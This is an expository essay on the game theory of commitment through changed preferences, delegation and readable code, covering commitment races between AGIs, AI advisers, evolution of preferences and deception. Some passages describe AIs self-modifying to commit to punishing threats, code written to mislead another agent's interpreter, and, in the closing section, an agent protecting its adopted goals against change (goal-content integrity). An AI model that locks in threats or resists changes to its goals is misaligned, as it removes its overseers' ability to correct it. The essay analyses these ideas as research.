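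In two equilibria, one agent is stubborn and the other gives way. Each agent prefers the one in which it is stubborn, and if they choose at the same time, they may not know which to expect. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random whether to become stubborn. If the other agent becomes stubborn with probability *c*, becoming stubborn is worth 0.7(1 - *c*) and staying flexible is worth 0.5 - 0.2*c*. These are equal when *c* is 0.4. Both agents are then stubborn 16 percent of the time, and when that happens they get nothing. Each gets 0.42 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither could commit.

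The more a stubborn agent demands, the more often deadlock occurs and the less each agent expects to get. Let *g* be the amount that a lone stubborn agent gains over an equal split, which is 0.2 in the table. Each agent then becomes stubborn with probability 2*g*, deadlock occurs with probability 4*g*², and each agent expects 0.5 - 2*g*². If a stubborn agent held out for 0.8 instead of 0.7, deadlock would occur 36 percent of the time and each agent would expect 0.32.

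In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford used a conflict of this kind to explain why rational bargainers sometimes fail to agree. He built on Schelling's picture of bargaining as a struggle to commit first. In Crawford's model, bargainers who take a firm position learn only afterwards how much they would lose by backing down. An attempted commitment may therefore fail, and each side can gamble that its own commitment will hold and the other's will fail.

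In the stubbornness game, making commitments less reliable reduces deadlock only if they succeed less than 40 percent of the time. Suppose an attempt to become stubborn works with probability *s* and otherwise leaves the agent flexible. If *s* is below 0.4, each agent does better by trying, regardless of what the other does, so both try. When *s* is 0.3, they deadlock 9 percent of the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.455. If *s* is above 0.4, the agents in the mixed equilibrium try just often enough that each is stubborn 40 percent of the time, so deadlock stays at 16 percent. Cutting the success rate from 100 percent to 50 percent would therefore make no difference, because the agents would compensate by trying more often.

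### Commitment races

If one agent can commit before the other, it gets 0.7, so both want to be first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push advanced AI systems into making commitments before they have thought them through.

His argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of each choice and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to others who are already committed. Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, even if the other did so earlier, because an agent that learns of a commitment will adapt to it. An agent that studies its rivals before committing may therefore discover a commitment it would have been better off not knowing about.

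Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Years later they meet and are locked into war.

The two standards can conflict even when they give similar answers. In the earlier bargain between a risk-averse and a risk-neutral agent, Nash's solution gave the risk-averse agent 1/3 of the unit, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.38. If the risk-neutral agent insists on 2/3 and the risk-averse agent insists on 0.38, their demands add up to about 1.05, and they would fight over the extra 0.05.

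Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this might commit before they have enough experience to choose well. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each would benefit from committing sooner than the rest. Ruinous threats are rare among people, but he thinks they may be more common among AIs. People can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI may only have to change its code. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. Even so, he is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

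Critics reply that a sensible agent would not surrender to whoever committed first. Say an agent thinks $5 is a fair share of $10, and the other side has committed to demanding $6. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the other side expects slightly less than $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. This policy also works well when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the risk-averse agent thought 0.62 was a fair share for the other side, and the other side demanded 2/3, the agent would still accept about 93 percent of the time.

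The reply shows that racing isn't inevitable, but it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's argument, which was about agents that always choose the best option available at the time. An agent that sometimes rejects $4 when the alternative is nothing has a different disposition. It must acquire that disposition before the demand arrives, so its policy is also an early commitment. The policy discourages a rival from demanding $6 if the rival expects this policy before choosing its demand. A rival that committed itself without considering the policy will still demand $6, and some deals will fail.

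In the stubbornness game, an agent gains by becoming stubborn only if fewer than 40 percent of the agents it meets are already stubborn. A newcomer to a mostly stubborn population therefore does better by being flexible. But it can rely on this only if it knows what the others are like before it commits, and the race to commit discourages it from finding out.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that a superintelligent AI could escape a rival's influence by committing itself before simulating the rival. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method could keep that overlap from causing a disaster.

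The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, suggests a more conditional commitment, in which an agent carries out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split. Both agents should prefer the split to playing the original game if it gives each more than they expect from playing. In the stubbornness game, each expects 0.42 from the mixed equilibrium, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than that, including an equal one. The Foundation acknowledges that the method is brittle, because it fails if the agents use different standards to choose the split or estimate the payoffs differently. An agent confident that the other will give way would also turn down the offer, since it expects 0.7.

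### Changing together

Some changes of preference help only if both sides make them. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players move at the same time, a player gains nothing by acquiring a liking for cooperating with cooperators if the other stays selfish. But if both acquire it and it is worth 2 to each, then with the earlier payoffs each gets 5 from cooperating with a cooperator and 4 from exploiting one. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and by their original preferences each gets 3 from it, compared with 1 from mutual defection. If one player went back to its original preferences, it would defect. The other would foresee this and defect as well, leaving both with 1, so neither has a reason to go back as long as they expect to cooperate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and each player will cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

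In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023) reach a similar result with players who stop caring about certain differences in payoffs. If both players in the dilemma treat payoffs of 3 and 4 as equally good, neither has a reason to exploit a cooperator. Both still prefer 1 to 0, so they defect against a defector.

Preferences of this kind could help the two owners. Suppose each manager considers any profit of at least 1/8 good enough, but tries to earn as much as possible when 1/8 is out of reach. If each firm produces 1/4, both earn 1/8 and neither manager has a reason to change their output.

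An owner can't earn more than 1/8 by giving its manager different preferences. The two firms can earn at most 1/4 between them, so if the rival still earns 1/8, at most 1/8 is left. If the rival earns less, its manager maximises profit, and the most an owner can earn against such a manager is the leader payoff, which is also 1/8. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that players can sustain an outcome in this way if it gives each at least its leader payoff and no other outcome is better for one without being worse for the other.

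They also find that when one player's aggression makes the other back down, as in the quantity game, a player who coarsens its preferences alone treats the other worse than would be optimal under its original preferences, but if both do so, each treats the other better. Managers who like output don't follow this pattern, because they remain aggressive toward a restrained rival, whereas a satisfied manager leaves such a rival alone.

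Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) had already shown that hired agents can support cooperation if their contracts are public. An owner can reward its agent for reaching a cooperative target, so the agent has no reason to exceed it. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied players who can rule out some of their own actions before they play. They found that in some games these restrictions lead to an outcome both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

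In the price game, for example, each firm publicly rules out every price except 33 and 16.50. If both charge 33, each earns 1,089, the most they can earn together at equal prices. A firm that dropped to 16.50 while the other stayed at 33 would also earn 1,089, so neither gains by doing so. But if one firm had kept the freedom to charge slightly less than 33, the other would find 16.50 more profitable and switch to it. The undercutting firm would then earn at most 851. Giving up the prices in between removes each firm's temptation to undercut slightly, and keeping 16.50 lets it respond severely if the other undercuts.

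Software can make such conditions more explicit. As the Effective Altruism Foundation describes it, Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other player's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But it would defect against an equally cooperative program that differed by one line, so computer scientists have looked for versions that don't require an exact match.

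A player can also use binding conditions to extort another. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player threatens another with a reward. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right, with Row's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 14 | 9, 13 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 10, 10 |

Bottom is always better for Row, so Column plays Right and both get 10. Column then makes a binding offer that unless Row pays 3, Column will give Row 2 whenever Row plays Top. If Row refused, the reward would make Top its better action, Column would respond with Left, and Row would end with 6. Row therefore does better to pay the 3 and keep 7.

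Row could defeat the scheme by changing its preferences. If Row came to dislike playing Top by more than 1, the reward would no longer tempt it, so it could refuse to pay, go on playing Bottom and keep its 10. But if Column committed before Row acquired this dislike, and could demand payment at once, Row would have to pay.

### AI advisers and agents

An owner who hires an aggressive manager deliberately chooses someone with different preferences. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that choosing an AI adviser that shares all of one's preferences can backfire, even though it might seem safest. Most of the paper is about whether an AI can give public advice that helps defenders without helping attackers, but it also describes two games in which a well-informed AI harms a defender by trying to help.

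In the first game, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two attacks. A wrong guess gives the defender -10 against either attack. The defender's payoff is listed first.

| | Attack L | Attack R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| No guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without an AI, guessing is too risky, so the defender declines. The attacker expects this and chooses R, and the defender gets 3. Suppose instead that the defender has an AI that knows the state, shares the defender's goals, and can speak to the defender privately. Guessing correctly gives the defender 1 more than declining, whichever attack comes, so the AI always reveals the state. The attacker knows about the AI and expects a correct guess, so it switches to L. The defender ends with 2, because the attacker's switch lowers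 the defender's payoff by 2 while the information raises it by only 1.

The AI could restore the original result by keeping quiet, but a promise of silence wouldn't be credible. If the attacker believed it and chose R, the AI could raise the defender's payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking its promise. An AI would stay silent if it disliked revealing the state enough to outweigh that gain of 1. If the attacker knew about this dislike, the defender would get 3 again, so the defender is better off with an AI whose goals differ slightly from its own.

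The second game resembles the castle whose owner can't lie, but here the AI can prove to everyone whether the defender is strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that shares the defender's goals will prove that a strong defender is strong, and the defender then gets 3 because the attacker holds off. The attacker can again infer weakness from silence, so it makes a major attack on a weak defender, who gets -10. If strength and weakness are equally likely, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to -3.5.

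A mild dislike of disclosure is not always enough. If the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness, a strong defender that says nothing gets 0 instead of 3. An AI whose dislike is worth 2 would still disclose the defender's strength, so the attacker would be right to read silence as weakness. If the dislike is worth more than 3, the AI stays silent whatever the attacker believes, so its silence reveals nothing. Mattsson and colleagues frame the solution as a commitment to say nothing useful, made before the AI learns the defender's strength.

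In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) ask what happens when people choose between AI agents that will act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Each person sees which AI the other has chosen before they play a prisoner's dilemma. Some people are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but prefer to defect if they expect the other person to defect. Nobody can see another person's type.

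In Ao and Wu's numerical example, two cooperators each get 3 and two defectors each get 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3. Without AI, they will cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because otherwise a stranger is too likely to be selfish. A moral AI shows that its user will cooperate, which makes other conditional cooperators willing to cooperate in return. Some therefore choose a moral AI even when conditional cooperators make up as little as a sixth of the population.

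Selfish people can also see who has a moral AI, and they exploit those people. The table gives the average payoffs in Ao and Wu's model for several population shares, excluding the extra satisfaction. Without AI, everyone in these populations would get 1.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
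| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both groups gain from moral AI, but selfish people gain more. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher payoffs slowly spread, so conditional cooperators become rarer. As they do, fewer of those who remain find a moral AI worthwhile. A population that starts with 40 percent conditional cooperators ends up with about 17 percent, the point at which nobody uses the technology any more.

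Hiding the AI's constraint some of the time weakens this effect. If people see the other player's AI only half the time, they stop adopting the AI while conditional cooperators still make up a third of the population. A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. If the AI leaves its user free to defect 10 percent of the time, it becomes slightly more attractive, so people keep adopting it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5 percent.

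The moral AI's weakness is that it cooperates with everyone, like a player with an unconditional taste for cooperating. Ao and Wu also consider what happens if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI. There is then an equilibrium in which everybody chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Selfish people accept the constraint because they would otherwise have no partners. Both types get a payoff of 3, so conditional cooperators no longer do worse than selfish people. But there are other equilibria in which selfish people still do better, and the right to refuse doesn't determine which one a population will reach.

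## Whether others can see and believe the change

A defender gains nothing from becoming vengeful until attackers learn of the change, though they don't have to be certain of it. In the attack game, an attacker gets 3 from attacking a calm defender and -5 from attacking a vengeful one. If the attacker believes the defender is vengeful with probability *v*, the expected value of attacking is 3 - 8*v*, so it does not attack when *v* is above 3/8.

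Since the attacker responds only to what it believes, a defender would do better to seem vengeful without becoming so. Suppose one attacker in ten strikes regardless. A vengeful defender that everyone recognises gets -6 from that attacker and 0 from the rest, for an average of -0.6. A calm defender that passes for vengeful also gets 0 from the rest, but it doesn't retaliate against the one that strikes, so it gets -4 there and averages -0.4. The gain from faking is larger in the trust game, where a trustee that only seems to have a conscience gets 4 instead of 2.

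Attackers know this too, so the easier a display of anger is to fake, the less it deters them. Suppose 5 percent of defenders are vengeful and all of them show it. If 20 percent of calm defenders can fake the display, only about 21 percent of the angry-looking defenders are vengeful, and attackers ignore it. The display deters attackers only if fewer than about 9 percent of calm defenders can fake it. If a third of all defenders were vengeful, it would work even if four in five calm defenders could fake it.

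Attackers might prefer to judge a defender by its past behaviour. According to Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the usual assumption in security games, which model a defender protecting targets, is that the attacker watches the defender many times and learns how often she takes each action before choosing his own. Conitzer is interested in cases where the attacker can observe some aspects of her actions but not others.

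A taste for revenge is hard to observe from past behavior because nobody sees it in action as long as it deters attacks. A vengeful defender and a calm one have the same record if nobody attacks either of them. A conscience is easier to demonstrate, since a trustee has to keep its word every time someone relies on it. But a selfish trustee with a reputation to protect would build the same record.

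### Commitments seen through noise

In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell pointed out that models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. He found that even a slight chance of misreading the move can eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998) tested this claim in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* with the following game. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

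| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 3.20, 4.80 | 6.40, 3.20 |
| Leader plays Down | 1.60, 0.80 | 4.80, 2.40 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so if the follower can't see the leader's move, she expects Up and plays Left, and the leader gets 3.20. If she can see the move, the leader plays Down, she responds with Right, and the leader gets 4.80.

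Suppose the follower receives a message about the leader's move that is right 99 percent of the time. If she is certain that the leader will play Down, she will dismiss a message of "Up" as an error and play Right anyway. But a leader who knew this would switch to Up and get 6.40, so her belief would be wrong. If she is certain that the leader will play Up, she will dismiss a message of "Down" and play Left, so the leader has no reason to play Down. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore Up-Left, just as if she received no message.

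Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader plays Down 99 percent of the time. An "Up" message is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it. She plays Right after every "Down" message and after about half of the "Up" messages. The leader averages 4.78, almost as much as if the follower could see perfectly. If the messages are wrong 10 percent of the time, the leader plays Down 90 percent of the time and averages 4.60.

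Van Damme and Hurkens proved that the kind of game Bagwell analysed always has an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. They also gave reasons for expecting players to choose that equilibrium over the others. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger reached a similar but weaker conclusion for any number of players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). They showed that in nearly all games, at least one outcome that backward induction allows without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome when there is a little noise.

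Huck and Müller had 120 economics students in Berlin play the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. The messages were right 100, 99 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. In the 99 percent group, the number of leaders who played Down rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. In the 90 percent group, it rose from 7 to 14. Another group played ten rounds with 90 percent accurate messages, and the number rose from 3 out of 11 to 9.

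Inexperienced leaders were therefore cautious when the noise was obvious, but experienced ones behaved much as van Damme and Hurkens would predict. This seems to be because followers treated the messages as accurate. Across all the noisy games, followers who received a message of "Down" played Left in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this.

A change of preferences can still work as a commitment when others see it imperfectly. The greater danger is that others are so sure of what an agent wants that they dismiss any evidence that it has changed. For example, an attacker that is certain all defenders are calm will treat a show of rage as an act, while one that has met a few vengeful defenders will take it more seriously.

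A small cost of observing the leader's move can undermine commitment as much as noise can. In Huck and Müller's game, a follower who was certain of the leader's move would not pay even a pfennig to check it, and a leader whom nobody checked would play Up. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, such a cost leaves players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for example if they usually choose the best action but sometimes make mistakes.

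Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the second player chooses how precise a signal to pay for, and finds a mixed-strategy equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. Even so, an agent that has changed its preferences would be wise to make the change as easy to check as it can.

### Secret contracts

Hiring a delegate as a commitment device has the same problem, because outsiders often can't read the delegate's contract. In the example of two competing firms, a rival who can't see an aggressive manager's contract has no reason to produce less than 1/3. A manager who values each unit at an extra 1/4 will produce about 0.46, and the owner's profit will fall from 0.111 to 0.095.

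Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts don't change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes when the principal (the person who hires the agent) and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and when everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job well.

Katz thought these conditions usually don't hold. A principal may then include contract terms only to motivate the agent or share risk, and those terms may also commit the agent in dealings with others. Outsiders who understand why the principal needs such terms can predict them without reading the contract. Similarly, people might guess that a night watchman has a short temper, since timid people rarely take the job.

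Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that Katz left out an important case, in which outsiders can see that someone has hired a delegate but can't see the terms. In one ultimatum game, a proposer has $6 and offers a responder either $1 or $5. Without a delegate, the responder would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

Suppose the responder can pay a small fee to hire a delegate. A tough contract rewards the delegate for rejecting $1 or accepting $5, while a weak one rewards the delegate for accepting either. The proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. Offering $5 leaves the proposer with $1 for certain. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. The proposer therefore offers $5 only if the chance of a tough contract is at least 4/5.

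In one equilibrium, the responder doesn't hire anyone because the proposer would assume that any delegate was weak. In another, she hires a tough delegate and the proposer offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second more reasonable because no responder would pay a delegate to accept a dollar she could have accepted herself. A proposer who sees a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough. They extend this reasoning to a large class of games in which only one side can delegate, the fee is low, and the principal can't renegotiate the contract once play begins.

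The argument has a weakness. If proposers offer $5 to every delegate, the responder does as well with a weak delegate as with a tough one. She does better with a weak delegate if a proposer occasionally offers $1, because the weak delegate will accept it. So the responder has no reason to choose the tough contract that the proposer expects. An agent that visibly gives up a lot to alter its own preferences, but can't show the result, has the same problem. Others can tell that it hoped to gain something, but not whether its preferences changed.

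*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which unobserved delegation helps, even though the players could have played for themselves. Whether it helps depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation.

Proposers in experiments don't seem to reason as Koçkesen and Ok recommend. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play ultimatum games with delegates. Delegating was supposed to make responders look tough, but it reduced their share when proposers couldn't observe it, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept low offers.

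Proposers, however, gained from using delegates, whether or not they had a choice about it. A proposer already moves first and so doesn't need a delegate to commit. Fershtman and Gneezy's result shows that a delegate can change how people bargain for reasons unrelated to commitment, which makes it harder to infer commitment from the fact that someone gains by delegating.

Some people also pretend to delegate. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which a proposer could let a third party decide, but the responder couldn't check whether the proposer had done so. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it.

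### Which preferences spread

Economists have also asked which preferences would survive if nobody deliberately chose them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) describes the standard version, in which a player takes the action that is best by her subjective preferences but receives an objective, material payoff. These payoffs determine which preferences become more common, whether through inheritance or because people imitate success.

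Suppose attackers in the attack game recognise a defender's preferences with probability *p* and otherwise learn nothing. If nearly all defenders are calm, attackers who learn nothing will attack. Calm defenders always get -4, while a vengeful one gets 0 if attackers recognise it and -6 if they don't, for an average of -6(1 - *p*). Vengeful defenders therefore do better, and become more common, if *p* is above 1/3.

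Once more than 3/8 of defenders are vengeful, attackers who learn nothing about a defender don't attack. Vengeful defenders then get 0, while calm ones are attacked whenever attackers recognise them, so vengefulness has the advantage even if *p* is tiny. If *p* is between 0 and 1/3, vengefulness can therefore persist where it is common but can't spread where it is rare.

If nobody can see preferences, vengefulness doesn't last. When most defenders are vengeful, calm ones enjoy the same protection and lose less to the occasional attacker who strikes anyway. The share of vengeful defenders therefore shrinks, eventually falling below 3/8. Attackers then attack everyone, and since a defender who retaliates loses another 2, the remaining vengeful defenders die out.

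Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2001) proved a general version of this result. When preferences are hidden, the overall pattern of play in a stable population must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs. Galeazzi and Franke quote the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who concluded that the approach with unobservable preferences "leads to no new results."

The outcome can be very different when players can see one another's preferences. In a population that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone gets 1. Suppose a few players come to prefer cooperating with one another and defecting against everyone else. They get 3 when they meet one another and 1 otherwise, so they do better than the rest and spread. In 1990, Robson described this kind of recognition as a secret handshake.

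Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya compared different degrees of visibility in a 2007 paper. If players can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it gives the players the highest possible total payoff. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium. For outcomes without randomising, the first result holds approximately when visibility is almost perfect, and the second when it is almost absent. But even slight visibility can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if preferences were completely hidden, because players with new preferences then have some chance of recognising one another and coordinating on a better outcome. Halpern and colleagues found the same contrast for players who ignore small differences in payoffs. Their results hold if others are likely enough to notice a change of preferences, but only Nash equilibria remain if the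 chance of noticing is close to zero.

Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel (2007) found that such commitment effects are common. In almost any game, and for almost any family of distortions, such as different degrees of spite or overconfidence, a player gains materially from some amount of the distortion because of how others respond to it. Evolution will therefore not produce a population of people who simply maximise their material payoffs. They found that this can also be true when others see preferences only imperfectly.

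This doesn't mean that populations end up better off. The two owners with aggressive managers, for example, earn lower profits. The paper by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reaches a more optimistic conclusion because it allows any preference to arise, including a preference for cooperating only with one's own kind. If the available preferences differ only in aggressiveness, nobody can cooperate selectively in this way.

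Unselfish preferences can also spread without anyone seeing them if people with similar preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Altruists then receive more help because they meet other altruists more often. This isn't commitment, because the extra help doesn't come from changing anyone's expectations.

### When deception evolves too

Models that assume a fixed degree of visibility leave out mimicry. If cooperators prosper because others recognise them, anyone who can copy their signs without cooperating will prosper even more. Robson and Samuelson objected that signals such as a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes, and their links to particular emotions, also evolved. They thought the theory would be incomplete until it explained these signals and the reactions to them as well as the preferences.

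*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models individuals who each have preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, with a larger fitness penalty for higher levels. When two people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees the other's preferences and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees the other's preferences.

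In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two cooperators each get 3 and someone who exploits a cooperator gets 4. Everyone cooperates and punishes known defectors, but a player can become clever enough to deceive half of the people she meets by giving up 0.4 of her payoff. A deceiver gets 4 when she succeeds and can get 3 by cooperating when she fails, so she averages 3.1 after the reduction. Deception therefore spreads and cooperation breaks down. If she had to give up 0.6, she would average 2.9 and cooperation would survive.

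Heller and Mohlin state this condition by comparing two numbers. The gain from deviating is the most a player can add to her payoff by departing from the efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. The effective cost of deception is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of a level's extra cost divided by its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. It is 0.8 when the extra cost is 0.4 and 1.2 when the extra cost is 0.6. In most games where players can punish a deviator, the efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

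A population of defectors isn't stable, even when deception takes little effort. The cleverest deceivers still meet people of their own level, whom they can't fool. If they defect against each other, a newcomer of the same level can copy their behaviour toward everyone else, cooperate with its own kind, and do better. Heller and Mohlin conclude that in nearly all games only efficient outcomes can be stable. When deception takes little effort in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't stable either, so the population never settles down.

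Heller and Mohlin's conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that equally sophisticated people see each other's preferences. They call this assumption seemingly mild and relax it in an extension. But two equally skilled liars might instead fool each other, and then neither could tell which partners were safe to cooperate with.

In their model, people with different levels of sophistication can also coexist when they play rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The more sophisticated players win more often, but what they give up to be more sophisticated cancels out the gain.

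### Reading people

Laboratory experiments suggest that people can judge one another's dispositions only slightly better than chance. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Participants spent half an hour together in groups of three before playing a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They also predicted what each partner would do.

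Participants were right in 81 percent of their predictions of cooperation and 57 percent of their predictions of defection. Random predictions would have been right about 74 and 26 percent of the time, respectively, because about 74 percent of choices were cooperative. Participants may have relied on what their partners said as well as how they looked.

This supports the assumption in Frank's model and Gauthier's condition that people can recognise cooperators better than chance. It doesn't show that cooperators benefit from being recognisable. Of the people whom others expected to defect, 43 percent cooperated, which is more than the one in three needed to make trust worthwhile in the trust game. If people who looked unreliable kept their promises that often, a truster would do best to trust even them, and opportunists would earn more than honest people.

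Lawrence Ian Reed, Peter DeScioli and Steven Pinker studied threats in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014). Proposers in an ultimatum game watched a clip of a responder with an angry or neutral face. They also read a message in which the responder demanded either half of the money or 70 percent of it and threatened to reject anything less. Proposers offered more to an angry responder when the demand was for 70 percent, but the face made no difference when the demand was for half.

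This pattern fits the idea that anger makes threats credible. Many people will reject offers of less than half, so a threat to do so is believable without an angry face. A threat to reject anything below 70 percent is harder to believe without one. But the experiment measured how proposers respond to anger, not whether angry-looking responders are more likely to reject an offer.

For *Predictably Angry* (2018), Boris van Leeuwen and colleagues photographed responders before telling them which game they would play. Observers then saw pairs of photographs, each showing one responder who had accepted a low offer and one who had rejected one, and guessed which was which. They were right roughly 55 percent of the time, about 10 percent better than chance. The researchers also filmed responders as they received their offers and found that those who reacted angrily were more likely to reject them.

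A photograph would therefore rarely change an attacker's mind. An attacker who judges correctly 55 percent of the time instead of 50 has evidence about 1.2 times as likely to come from a vengeful defender as from a calm one. In the attack game, this could change the decision of an attacker who already put the chance of revenge at just over a third. An attacker who started at 5 percent would need evidence more than 11 times as likely to come from a vengeful defender as from a calm one.

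### Reading code

Computer programs can in principle do better, because one program can read another's source code before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, in a game where each player chooses a program instead of an action.

Conditional cooperation is hard to define without circularity. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes a widespread intuition that if players could observe one another's strategies, each would cooperate after seeing that the other was also a conditional cooperator. But then each player's action depends on the other's. An exact-copy test avoids this circularity because it compares only the text of the programs, not what they would do.

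*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another solution, a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It therefore defects against a program that always defects, and it doesn't require its partner to have identical code.

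Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true," the system can also prove the statement. Let the statement be that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds this proof and cooperates.

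In a game played only once, programs of this kind can also sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. Without readable programs, players would usually need to play the game repeatedly to achieve this.

A readable program can also make changing preferences unnecessary. A calm defender could use one to retaliate automatically, as long as attackers knew that the defender couldn't override it.

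In practice, reading code is often much harder than these examples suggest. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine how every program will behave. A program that searches for proofs must stop at some point, so it may defect against a partner that would have cooperated. Many modern AI systems are even harder to read because they consist of neural networks with millions of parameters. Lin and colleagues note that very different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour, and that feeding one network's parameters into another would be impractical and wouldn't have a clear meaning.

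Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use a large language model to interpret each other's code. The model then revises its own agent's program, using the results of play and tests of whether the program runs. They report that the method works in several simple coordination games and a game where agents forage for food together. They acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the basic idea first. All of these tasks reward cooperation, so neither agent has much to gain by writing code that misleads the other's interpreter.

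Even code that others can read perfectly may not reveal an agent's goals. A program that retaliates after every attack could belong to a defender that enjoys revenge, one that only wants to deter attacks, or one that is following someone else's orders. The difference doesn't matter in the attack game as long as the program controls the response, but the agent's goals will determine what it does in situations the program doesn't cover.

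Some programs contain an explicit utility function, and an agent could adopt new preferences by rewriting it. To believe the change, others would need more than the published function. They would have to confirm that it controls what the agent does and that no other part of the program can override it. They would also need to know that the agent is running the code it has shown and hasn't left important decisions to another program.

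## Whether the commitment lasts, and whether keeping it is rational

Observers who have read an agent's goals correctly still need to know whether it will have them when it matters. A changed preference has an advantage here over a promise or a resolution, because an agent has a reason to protect its final goals. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity, and it applies to adopted goals as much as to original ones.

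A calm defender that has only resolved to retaliate drops the resolution once it is attacked. But a defender with a taste for revenge worth 3 would refuse a pill that removed the taste. The pill would lead it to do nothing, which its current preferences value at -4, while they value retaliating at -3.

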